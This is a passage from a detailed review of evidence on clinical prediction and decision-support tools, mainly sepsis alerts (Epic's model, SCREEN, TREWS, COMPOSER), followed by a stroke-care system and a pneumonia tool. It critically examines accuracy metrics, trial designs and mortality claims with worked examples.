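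Wong and colleagues therefore also judged every score separately, counting a high score as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours. The PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. The thresholds that had caught 60% of cases per stay now had a sensitivity of only 25% to 44%. Staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis within four hours, or 21 to 35 with a 12-hour window.

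These numbers overstate the workload in practice. A patient whose score stays high for five hours contributes 20 high scores, and few hospitals would want 20 alerts about the same person. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

### Warning before clinicians acted

Version 2 largely avoided the steep drop in AUROC that Kamran and colleagues found in version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

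The median warning times in the table, from 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, cover only patients whom the model correctly flagged and exclude the 40% of cases it missed. Warning times also vary widely between patients. In Oregon, about a quarter of the correct alerts gave essentially no warning.

The model was live during this study, which could have inflated its accuracy. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was no more common after the switch to version 2 than before. This is some evidence against inflation, but all four systems had previously used alerts from version 1, which may have inflated the earlier rates in the same way.

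Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem with a silent trial, running a locally fitted version 2 for almost six months at nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. They conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly before clinicians recognized sepsis. The culture and antibiotic results support that conclusion, but the lactate result does not fit it well. Doctors often order lactate when they suspect sepsis, so version 2 may still get some of its accuracy from their suspicion.

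The model also does little for patients who are already very ill when they arrive. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, because they are unreliable without one. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model's sensitivity was 60% among the remaining cases, so it gave a usable warning for only about 42% of the total.

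### Counting patients or counting predictions

Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area between August and October 2024. Patients developed sepsis during 1,049 of those stays. The model ran silently and was the general version, not fitted to local data. The team used a threshold of 25, which Epic had recommended for a first evaluation.

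Researchers first gave each hospital stay one score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset. For everyone else, it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about 6 false alerts for every true one. Using the same software and patients, they then judged the predictions made throughout each stay by whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

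A simplified, invented example with two patients shows how this can happen. The software scores each patient every three hours, and a score of 25 or more triggers an alert.

| Hours after arrival | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 28 | 8 | 10 | 30 | 12 | 35 | Sepsis begins |
| Patient B | 20 | 22 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 11 | Goes home |

The model performs perfectly when evaluated per patient. Patient A's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis is 35, and the highest score for Patient B, who does not develop sepsis, is 22. The model therefore ranks the two patients correctly, for an AUROC of 1.0, and gives one true alert and no false ones.

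Counting each prediction separately gives twelve scores. Only two of them, Patient A's 12 and 35, came within the eight hours before sepsis, so the other ten should be lower. The 35 is higher than all ten, but the 12 is higher than only three (8, 10 and 11). The model therefore ranks 13 of the 20 possible pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.65. Patient A's nurse received three alerts, at hours 3, 12 and 18, and only the last came within eight hours of sepsis.

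In the per-patient method, the researcher knows when sepsis began and looks only at the hours just before it, which leaves out the alerts at hours 3 and 12. The nurse at hour 3 did not know when sepsis would begin. Real patients without sepsis tend to leave much sooner than Patient B. At Tufts, their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the software had little time to give them a false alert. If their stays had been long, taking the highest score from the entire stay would have made the model look worse.

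Counting per patient still makes sense for some decisions, such as whom to put on a watchlist. Tuttle and colleagues acknowledge that when predictions are counted instead, the result depends on the time window the researcher chooses. But a hospital that plans to interrupt staff with each alert should know how often an individual alert will be right.

### Muting repeat alerts

Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it appears, to limit alert fatigue. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

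For example, Patient A's alert at hour 3 mutes the software until hour 11. The next alert, at hour 12, mutes it until hour 20, so the score of 35 at hour 18 triggers no alert. The nurse now gets two false alerts and misses the only true one. Tuttle and colleagues think this happened often at Tufts, because patients who developed sepsis commonly had false alerts earlier.

This is a drawback of the silencing that Wong and colleagues recommend, but an AUROC of 0.53 probably overstates it. The calculation counts the alert at hour 12 as wrong because sepsis was nine hours away. But a nurse who examined Patient A at hour 12 might have watched more closely afterward and noticed the change by hour 18 without another alert. A hospital could also let a sharp rise in the score override the silencing, although none of these studies tested that.

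### Why the studies disagree about individual predictions

The per-prediction AUROC was 0.62 at Tufts but between 0.75 and 0.86 in the four-system study. The studies differed in several ways that could explain this:

- **Local fitting.** The four systems had fitted the model to their own patients, and Tufts had not. Tuttle and colleagues expect that fitting it would have improved their results.
- **Time window.** Tufts looked eight hours ahead, while Wong and colleagues used windows of 4 hours, 12 hours and the rest of the stay.
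- **Averaging by hour.** Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, then took a weighted average. Wong and colleagues did not separate predictions by hour.
- **Definition of sepsis.** Tufts measured organ damage with qSOFA, a short bedside version of SOFA based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The four systems used the full score, which includes laboratory results.

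The time window probably matters least. Dutta and colleagues also looked eight hours ahead and got an AUROC of 0.84, and at the four systems the AUROC hardly changed between 4-hour and 12-hour windows. The definition of sepsis could matter more. Using the same model and patients, Dutta and colleagues got a per-stay AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on the definition.

Local fitting seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the Tufts model did about as well as the fitted ones when counted per patient. Its AUROC of 0.86 is in the middle of the four systems' range. Hourly averaging is therefore a likely cause of much of the gap. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, and scores tended to be highest at the start. If a study pools predictions from all hours, giving higher scores to new arrivals than to people on their fifth day raises a model's AUROC. Comparing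 patients only with others at the same hour removes that advantage. Nobody has yet tried both methods on the same set of scores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

The studies agree much more closely on false alerts. The Tufts study found 24 false alerts for each true one, or 25 evaluations per true case, which is within the range of 21 to 35 that Wong and colleagues found for a 12-hour window. A hospital planning its staffing can rely on that figure more than on any of the AUROCs.

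These studies all measured accuracy and do not show whether patients did better. A trial at MetroHealth compared patients treated with and without alerts from version 1, and reported that those with alerts received antibiotics sooner.

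## Sepsis alerts tested on deaths: SCREEN, TREWS and COMPOSER

The MetroHealth trial ran for four months in 2019 in one emergency department in Cleveland. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) reports that the hospital first ran Epic's alert silently for nine months. Just over half of the alerts came before the patient had received antibiotics, when a visible alert could still have changed treatment. The trial then divided patients by the last digit of an internal ID number. For 285 patients, the alert appeared on the department's tracking board and went to a pharmacist. For another 313, the software recorded the time of the alert without showing it to anyone, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*.

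| | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |

The difference in deaths could be due to chance, because only 48 patients died. It is also suspiciously large, since giving antibiotics 40 minutes sooner is unlikely to prevent two in five deaths. In the trial, the time to antibiotics explained only about 3% of the variation in days alive and out of hospital.

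The pharmacist probably accounts for some of the faster treatment. After a doctor ordered antibiotics, patients in the alert group received them in a median of 0.4 hours, compared with 0.7 hours in the other group. The model's accuracy doesn't affect that step, which may be why version 1 could speed up treatment at MetroHealth even though it predicted sepsis poorly elsewhere.

Three larger studies have reported fewer deaths with sepsis alerts, but each made a different comparison.

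| System | What triggers the alert | Who was compared | Reported difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | A fixed rule about three bedside signs | Patients on wards that showed alerts and on wards that hid them | 15% lower risk, after adjustment |
| TREWS | A learned model | Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within 3 hours and other patients with alerts | 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment |
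| COMPOSER | A learned model (deep learning) | Patients treated after the alert went live and a forecast based on earlier patients | 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast |

### SCREEN and the stepped-wedge design

SCREEN tested a sepsis alert at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021, and JAMA published the results in its March 4, 2025 issue. The alert fired when a ward patient had two of the three qSOFA signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or reduced alertness. It went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were expected to acknowledge it and record what they did. Ward staff were also trained to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch. On the comparison wards, the software applied the same rule without alerting staff.

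The trial used a stepped-wedge design. It divided 45 wards into nine groups of five and hid the alerts in every ward during the first period. In each later period, one more randomly chosen group began to show alerts, so every ward showed them by the tenth period. Hospitals often like this design because every ward eventually gets the new system and trainers can visit a few wards at a time.

The drawback is that patients with alerts mostly arrive later in the trial than patients without them, so any other change over time can look like an effect of the alert or hide one. The grid below shows a smaller version of the design, with three groups of wards and four periods. Each cell gives an invented number of deaths among 1,000 patients, in bold where the wards show alerts.

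| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wards A | 25 | **24** | **28** | **32** |
| Wards B | 25 | 30 | **28** | **32** |
| Wards C | 25 | 30 | 35 | **32** |

In period 2, 24 per 1,000 patients die with alerts and 30 per 1,000 die without them. In period 3, the figures are 28 and 35. The alert cuts deaths by 20% in both periods. But over the whole trial, 176 of 6,000 patients with alerts die (2.9%), compared with 170 of 6,000 without (2.8%). The benefit does not appear in the totals because mortality rises during the trial and most patients with alerts are in the later periods.

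A statistical model can recover the benefit by estimating the effects of the ward, the period and the alert together:

$$\log(\text{risk of death}) = \text{ward} + \text{period} + \theta \times \text{alert}$$

Here "alert" is 1 if the ward shows alerts and 0 if it does not. The adjusted relative risk is $e^{\theta}$, which is 0.8 in the invented grid. Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2021) published SCREEN's plan for this kind of analysis in *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*.

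### Deaths in SCREEN before and after adjustment

SCREEN's real totals resemble the invented ones. According to an appraisal by Critical Care Reviews, 937 of 29,442 patients on wards with alerts died in hospital within 90 days (3.2%), compared with 961 of 30,613 on wards without them (3.1%). After adjustment, the relative risk was 0.85, with a plausible range from 0.77 to 0.93. The researchers estimate that the alert prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, which would be about 140 deaths in the alert group. The raw totals don't show this reduction, so the alert can have prevented those deaths only if mortality on these wards would otherwise have risen.

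Mortality may well have been rising, because the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months into the trial. Patients in the alert group were more likely than the others to have COVID-19 on admission (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and to have a weakened immune system (22.7% compared with 15.8%). An adjustment that favors the alert is therefore reasonable.

But the pandemic also makes the adjustment less reliable. The formula above assumes that mortality rises and falls by the same proportion on every ward. That assumption could fail if the alert in the invented grid were useless and the normal death rates in the four periods were 25, 24, 28 and 32 per 1,000, but the hospital sent its COVID-19 patients to wards B and C in period 2 and to ward C in period 3, raising the rates there to 30 and 35. The grid would be the same, and the formula would still give a 20% reduction. If the COVID-19 patients had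 gone to wards already using the alert, it would have appeared to raise mortality. Adjusting for each patient's COVID-19 status would solve only part of the problem, because a surge also leaves staff with less time for other patients.

Because of COVID-19, the organizers extended two of the periods from two months to three and excluded data from wards while those wards served as intensive care units. Two wards dropped out of the analysis altogether, leaving 43.

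Some patients also moved between wards with and without active alerts, but the researchers counted each patient under the first ward they entered. Among patients who triggered an alert, nurses acknowledged it for 73% in the alert group and 12% in the comparison group. This mixing would normally make an alert look less effective than it is.

### What changed in care on the SCREEN wards

About 15% of patients in the alert group triggered the rule. Their treatment differed somewhat from that of patients who triggered it silently.

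| Care of patients who triggered the rule | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |

These changes seem too small to explain 140 fewer deaths. Among the 4,299 patients who triggered a visible alert, the differences amount to about 370 more people given antibiotics and about 330 more given fluids. Preventing one death for every two or three additional people treated would be extraordinary for either treatment. Some patients may have benefited from getting the same antibiotics sooner or from closer monitoring by a nurse, which this table would not show. Even so, the true reduction in deaths is probably smaller than 15%.

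The trial also found possible harms.

| Outcome | Alert group | Comparison group | Adjusted odds ratio (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-blue call | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

A code-blue call summons a resuscitation team, usually for a cardiac arrest. HealthManagement's summary, *electronic sepsis screening and mortality*, cautions that the increase in calls may not mean more cardiac arrests. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, so more antibiotic use could explain the increase in these infections. The increase in kidney replacement therapy (mainly dialysis) is harder to explain.

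Like the fall in deaths, all three harms could reflect the pandemic. But they come from the same kind of adjustment, so anyone who accepts the fall in deaths needs a specific reason to dismiss the harms. Other adjusted results favored the alert, with fewer patients needing drugs to raise their blood pressure and patients going home slightly sooner.

SCREEN is still the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives. It was a large randomized trial that counted deaths among all patients admitted to the wards, whether or not they had been diagnosed with sepsis. However, it counted patients discharged before day 90 as alive, so it missed any deaths after discharge.

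### TREWS: prompt and late responses to the same alert

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a learned model from Johns Hopkins University. When it raises an alert, a clinician evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the suspicion of sepsis. The main study of its effect on patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. The software monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers analyzed 6,877 who had sepsis and triggered an alert. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than among the other patients analyzed.

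All 6,877 of those patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt responses with late or absent ones. It has no group to show what would have happened without TREWS. If the doctors who confirmed alerts quickly would have recognized sepsis just as quickly on their own, the study could have found the same difference even if the software saved nobody.

The prompt responses may not have caused the difference either. Suppose the speed of the response makes no difference to any patient. In this example, 1,000 patients have typical sepsis, with fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. Another 1,000 have confusing symptoms, perhaps because they also have cancer or heart failure, and 20% of them die.

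| | Typical sepsis | Confusing symptoms | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within 3 hours | 700 | 400 | 150 of 1,100 (13.6%) |
| Confirmed later or never | 300 | 600 | 150 of 900 (16.7%) |

Patients with prompt confirmation have mortality 3 percentage points lower only because doctors recognized the typical cases sooner. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here how typical the illness looks, affects both the response and the outcome. A crowded emergency department could have the same effect by delaying confirmation and worsening other care.

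The TREWS researchers adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but this removes confounding only to the extent that the EHR records what made a patient hard to diagnose. Confounding can also work in the opposite direction, because doctors tend to hurry to the patients who look closest to death. The adjusted figure could therefore be too high or too low.

Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the system. Suchi Saria, who led the work, founded Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology from Johns Hopkins, and the university owns part of the company. These interests are a good reason to want a randomized trial run by people with no stake in the system, though they don't make the result wrong.

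### COMPOSER: deaths compared with a forecast

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. To limit false alarms, it labels a case "indeterminate" when the case differs too much from its training data. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, tested it at two emergency departments of the University of California San Diego. In earlier offline tests, its AUROC was about 0.94. At the threshold the hospitals chose, which gave a sensitivity of 80%, about one alert in five was correct.

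The hospitals first ran COMPOSER silently while physicians reviewed its alerts and the team adjusted the algorithm. The alerts went live on December 7, 2022. They appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, and listed the main reasons for the score. COMPOSER produced about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse. In more than half of cases, the nurse chose the response "Will notify MD immediately".

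The study compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before that date with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Mortality fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The reported reduction of 1.9 points is measured against a statistical forecast. The researchers used the earlier trend, the season, patients' other illnesses and similar factors to estimate that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. More than half of the reported benefit is therefore a predicted rise that did not happen. The plausible range for the forecast was 9.8% to 13.0%, so the observed 9.5% was just below it.

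The forecast depended heavily on the season, because the live period ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. But the earlier data included only one complete winter and part of another, at the height of the pandemic. That isn't much data for estimating what a normal winter would have been like.

Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two departments, in a hospital that serves many poorer patients. Staff followed the recommended sepsis care in 53.4% of cases, compared with a forecast of 48.4%.

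### More mild cases under the same label

An alert can lower the death rate from sepsis without saving anyone. Suppose a hospital records 100 patients with sepsis and 12 of them die, a mortality of 12%. After it switches on an alert, doctors order cultures and antibiotics for 20 more people with mild infections. Those people now meet the definition of sepsis, and all of them survive, as they would have without the alert. Mortality falls to 12 out of 120, or 10%, although 12 people still died.

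This bias could have affected COMPOSER's evaluation, because patients counted as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ damage and a clinician had taken a blood culture and given them at least four days of intravenous antibiotics.

The number of sepsis cases rose from about 7.2 a day before the alert's launch to 7.9 a day afterward. The percentages in the study imply about three sepsis deaths every four days in both periods. If the roughly 110 extra cases were all mild infections and none of those patients died, excluding them would put mortality after the launch at about 10.5%, slightly above the rate before it.

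There are also reasons to doubt this explanation. The live period was mostly winter, when serious infections and deaths from them normally rise. The patients also did not look less ill, as the median lactate was 2.4 in both periods and about one in six patients needed a ventilator. However, adding one mild case to every nine or ten others might not noticeably change those figures. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency departments, as SCREEN did on its wards, would have avoided the problem.

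Boussina and colleagues also examined how the alert might have saved lives. Patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when the nurse chose "Will notify MD immediately" than when the nurse closed the chart without responding. The researchers consider this a plausible explanation for the lower mortality. But patients also received antibiotics about 19 hours sooner when the nurse chose "Sepsis treatment/workup in progress". Their treatment had begun before the nurse responded to the alert, so the alert cannot explain most of that difference. Both groups probably included many people with obvious sepsis, and the promptly confirmed patients in the TREWS study may have too.

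Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, declined to average the mortality results from TREWS and COMPOSER because the two results measure different things. Their review of learned systems in clinical use also included the MetroHealth trial and a cluster-randomized sepsis trial in Thailand. Of the four sepsis studies, only those of TREWS and COMPOSER, which were not randomized, reported a mortality benefit.

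*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, from 2025, describes a later version of COMPOSER that passes uncertain cases to a language model. The model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses, including conditions that resemble sepsis, such as worsening heart failure.

### Other randomized and alternating trials

*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) reports a trial of learned models in four children's emergency departments. The models were used to identify children who did not yet have septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) but were likely to develop it. The trial was also stepped-wedge, with five ten-week periods. Of the children whose doctors suspected sepsis, 39.0% received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour when the alerts were on, compared with 38.9% when they were off. Septic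 shock was no less common with the alerts. Staff found the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and all four departments were still using them six months later.

That result is weak evidence against the alert, because only 1,331 of more than 200,000 visits met the criteria for the analysis. The odds ratio for septic shock was 1.12, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 2.46, so the alert could have nearly halved the odds of septic shock or more than doubled them.

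Another approach is to remind staff about treatment steps they have not completed. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, Leisman, Deng and colleagues switched such reminders on and off every seven days for a year at one hospital. Staff completed more of the recommended care when the reminders were on, but mortality was almost identical, at 8.4% and 8.3%.

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) reports a San Diego trial that randomly assigned 66 emergency physicians to receive feedback, or not, after their patients had left. To produce the feedback, a language model read each patient's record and checked whether the care had met Medicare's quality standard for sepsis. Care met the standard for 82.9% of patients in the feedback group and 70.1% in the other group, but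 deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. The largest improvement was in a fluid requirement that depends partly on documentation, so some of the gain may have been better record-keeping.

The feedback trial was randomized but may also have had a labelling problem. It analyzed only patients who met Medicare's criteria for severe sepsis, 180 in the feedback group and 121 in the other. A physician who reviewed the trial for McMaster University's evidence service suggested that doctors' knowledge of their own group may have influenced which patients entered the analysis. Random assignment cannot prevent this when the qualifying diagnosis comes after assignment.

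Another trial of a rule-based alert could soon add to the evidence from SCREEN. Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* lists 25,668 participants in a completed randomized trial, but the results do not appear to be out yet. The rule uses SIRS, an older set of criteria that includes temperature, pulse and white blood cell count. The trial's four groups should make it possible to separate the effect of alerting nurses from that of alerting doctors.

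### A simple rule against a learned model

Learned models generally look better than rules offline. During MetroHealth's silent run, Epic's score had a sensitivity of 90% for death or a long stay in intensive care among patients with suspected infection. Tarabichi compared this with qSOFA's sensitivity of 54% in another hospital's data. The specificities were similar, at 68% and 67%. The comparison is rough because the patients were different, but the gap in sensitivity is large.

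SCREEN, the only large randomized trial of sepsis alerts to report fewer deaths, used qSOFA, a rule-based score. A year earlier, Boussina and colleagues had written that older rule-based alerts sometimes improved quality measures but not patient outcomes. SCREEN is an exception if its statistical adjustment is correct.

These results do not show that the rule works better than the learned models. SCREEN had 60,055 patients, enough to detect a modest change in deaths, and no randomized sepsis trial described here tested a learned model on a similar scale. A trial as small as the one at MetroHealth would usually miss a 15% reduction in deaths. The hospitals also differed in how well they treated sepsis beforehand and in what staff did after an alert. SCREEN came with training for nurses and doctors, MetroHealth involved a pharmacist, and COMPOSER sent its alerts to nurses first, but any of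 these arrangements could be used with either a rule or a learned model.

At one community hospital, TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up that used SIRS and signs of organ damage, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Randomly assigning some wards to keep the old pop-up would have shown whether the learned model was better. The mortality study instead compared TREWS patients with each other.

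A fair trial of a rule against a learned model would use the same message, recipients and number of alerts per day in both groups, and vary only the software that chose the patients. If 3.1% of patients die without any alert, and a rule cuts deaths by 15% and a learned model by 20%, even a trial that randomized individual patients would need about 325,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a trial, a hospital that already has a working rule has little reason to expect that replacing it with a learned model will save more lives, although it may get fewer false alerts.

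## Stroke care in China and pneumonia care in Utah: learned readings joined to guideline rules

Sepsis alerts mostly warn staff that a patient may be ill and leave the treatment to them. Two other hybrid systems also recommend treatment. GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial published in the BMJ in March 2026, tested one for stroke in China. The other, ePNa, is a pneumonia tool that Intermountain Healthcare, a non-profit health group in Utah, built for its emergency departments. The stroke trial reported about a quarter fewer new strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths, and the ePNa study reported 38% lower odds of death. But the recorded changes in care were modest, and it is hard to see how they could have produced such large benefits.

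### From a brain scan to a prescription

An ischaemic stroke happens when a blocked artery cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain. Survivors risk having another, and the best drug for preventing it depends partly on what caused the first. The trial's registration, MedPath's *A Multi-centre, Cluster Randomized Controlled Trial of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision*, lists what the Chinese system does:

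1. It finds the fresh areas of damage (lesions) on an MRI scan and describes their pattern.
2. It classifies the type of stroke and its likely mechanism.
3. It issues alerts and recommends the treatment that guidelines give for preventing another stroke.

The system reads scans with a learned model and gives treatment advice using rules taken from guidelines. NeuroNews International's *AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025) describes the step between these as algorithmic classification, which could mean a decision tree written by specialists or a classifier fitted to past cases.

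Suppose a man's MRI shows three small fresh lesions, on both sides of the brain. A single blocked artery rarely causes this pattern, which suggests his heart is sending out clots. His record mentions atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form. The system classifies the stroke as coming from the heart and recommends an anticoagulant. Now suppose the record doesn't mention atrial fibrillation and the software finds only one of the three lesions. The stroke looks like one blocked small artery, the rules recommend aspirin or a similar drug, and his doctors may never look for the heart problem.

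Tools that other groups built for the same tasks give a rough idea of how often each step goes wrong. *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection* describes a neural network that found 93% of stroke lesions of at least one cubic centimetre. Its outlines were less exact, with an average Dice score of 0.69. The Dice score is twice the volume shared by the software's outline and a person's, divided by the sum of the two volumes, so a perfect match scores 1.0. For choosing a drug, finding the lesion probably matters more than tracing its edge, but the 93% figure excludes lesions smaller than one cubic centimetre, which were the important ones in the example.

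Classifying the cause of a stroke is harder. *StrokeClassifier*, a learned tool that works from discharge summaries, agreed with specialists on which of four causes a patient had in 74% of cases, and in 70% of cases from an outside dataset. Its developers trained it only on patients whose cause doctors had established. Discharge summaries also include the hospital's test results, so a system advising doctors earlier in the stay would have less information. Still, a wrong classification does not always lead to wrong treatment, since nearly all stroke patients need some of the same care, such as blood pressure control.

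### The trial in 77 hospitals

Researchers planned for 80 hospitals, grouped them by capacity and region, and randomly assigned them to the stroke system or usual care. Seventy-seven hospitals enrolled 21,603 patients between January 2021 and June 2023. Every patient had a stroke visible on MRI, so the trial did not test whether the software can distinguish a stroke from other conditions. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports the main results.

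| Outcome | With the system | Usual care | Adjusted result (plausible range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 of 11,054 (2.9%) | 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) | Hazard ratio 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 of 11,054 (4.0%) | 576 of 10,549 (5.5%) | Hazard ratio 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |
| Recommended care steps completed | 77,049 of 84,276 (91.4%) | 70,794 of 78,834 (89.8%) | Odds ratio 1.21 (1.17 to 1.26) |

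A new vascular event was another stroke (from a blockage or a bleed), a heart attack, or death from a vascular cause. The hazard ratio compares how quickly events happen in the two groups, so 0.74 means a 26% lower rate in the hospitals with the system. In absolute terms, they had one fewer event in three months for every 95 patients. Disability, bleeding and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly.

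### A small change in care and a large fall in events

The care score covers 13 recommended steps, eight early in the hospital stay and five at discharge, according to NeuroNews International's *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months*. It counts only the steps each patient was eligible for, an average of about 7.6 in the hospitals with the system.

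If those hospitals had matched the usual-care score and event rate, they would have completed about 1,370 fewer steps and had about 116 more events. If each of the extra steps had gone to a different patient with an average risk of 3.9% and removed that risk completely, the steps would have prevented about 54 events, less than half of the 116. If each step had instead cut the risk by a third, as a good preventive drug might, the total would have been about 18.

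The system may have improved care in ways that the score did not capture. A checklist of completed steps can miss whether a drug suited the cause of the stroke, how soon the patient got it and whether they kept taking it at home. News Minimalist's *AI decision support reduces stroke patients' subsequent vascular events* (2024), a short summary of a MedPage Today report, reports that doctors with the system prescribed more anticoagulants, more statins and more combinations of two clot-preventing drugs. But to prevent 116 events, unmeasured improvements that cut a patient's risk by a third would have had to reach about 8,800 of the 11,054 patients.

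Random assignment may also have left differences between the two groups of hospitals. If the researchers had randomized the same patients individually, the plausible range for the hazard ratio would have been roughly 0.64 to 0.86. The actual range, 0.58 to 0.93, is wider because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. A true reduction of 10% falls within that range and would be much easier to reconcile with the small change in care.

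The gap between the groups also kept growing after patients left hospital. From the fourth month to the twelfth, 1.1% of patients in the system group had a first new event, compared with 1.5% in the other group, a reduction about as large as in the first three months. Patients in the system group may have gone home on better drugs and stayed on them, or that group's hospitals may have had healthier patients or better clinics nearby. The researchers warn that differences in outpatient care could have affected the findings, according to BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care*.

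Finally, the trial was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew which hospitals had the system. Someone who feels dizzy six weeks after a stroke may not get another scan, and without one, a small new stroke would not enter the data. If doctors who trusted the system ordered fewer of those scans, the system would appear to prevent strokes that had only gone undetected. Independent experts reviewing the recorded events would not find these missed strokes.

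The system probably prevented some strokes, because the trial was large and randomized and the result held when the researchers analysed it by hospital. But the true reduction is probably smaller than 26%.

### Disability and deaths

It is not very surprising that disability did not improve in Zhang and colleagues' trial, although one physician who rated the paper for McMaster University's evidence service called the results "slightly anomalous" for that reason. The system did not advise on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot through a catheter, according to a news summary that the blogger oc1dean (2026) reposted in *Stroke Support System Linked to Fewer Vascular Events*. Patients could also join the trial up to seven days after their symptoms began, when it is usually too late to limit the damage from the first stroke. Preventing a second stroke in one patient out of 95 would barely change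 the overall disability rate.

In an early report of the trial, 11.8% of patients in the system group were disabled or dead at three months, compared with 9.6% in the usual-care group, according to NeurologyLive's *AI based support system provides significant benefits stroke care*. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.24, with a plausible range from 0.97 to 1.59, so the gap could be due to chance or to differences between the hospitals. If the effect were real, it would mean about 240 more people disabled or dead, twice the number of vascular events avoided.

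Some reports also credit the system with reducing deaths. At a European conference in May 2025, the researchers reported that 3.0% of patients in the system group and 3.5% in the other group died within a year, a highly significant difference after adjustment. The BMJ paper found no significant difference in deaths, and its result is the one to use. The conference analysis may not have fully allowed for the similarity of patients within a hospital. Its p-value for vascular events at three months was below 0.001, compared with 0.013 in the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024) and 0.01 in the BMJ paper, although the event rates were the same in all three.

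### How ePNa turns a patient's record into advice

Dean, Vines and colleagues (2022), in *A Pragmatic, Stepped-Wedge, Cluster-controlled Clinical Trial*, describe a tool that needs little input from doctors because it takes almost all its data from the EHR. It first helps the doctor judge how likely pneumonia is compared with other diagnoses.

It then scores severity with a formula called eCURB, which uses confusion, blood urea, breathing rate, blood pressure and age to predict the patient's chance of dying within 30 days. A prediction of 5% or more is one reason to recommend admission, and a low oxygen level is another. For a patient with a predicted risk of 2%, the system might therefore recommend treatment at home if their oxygen is normal, but admission if it is low.

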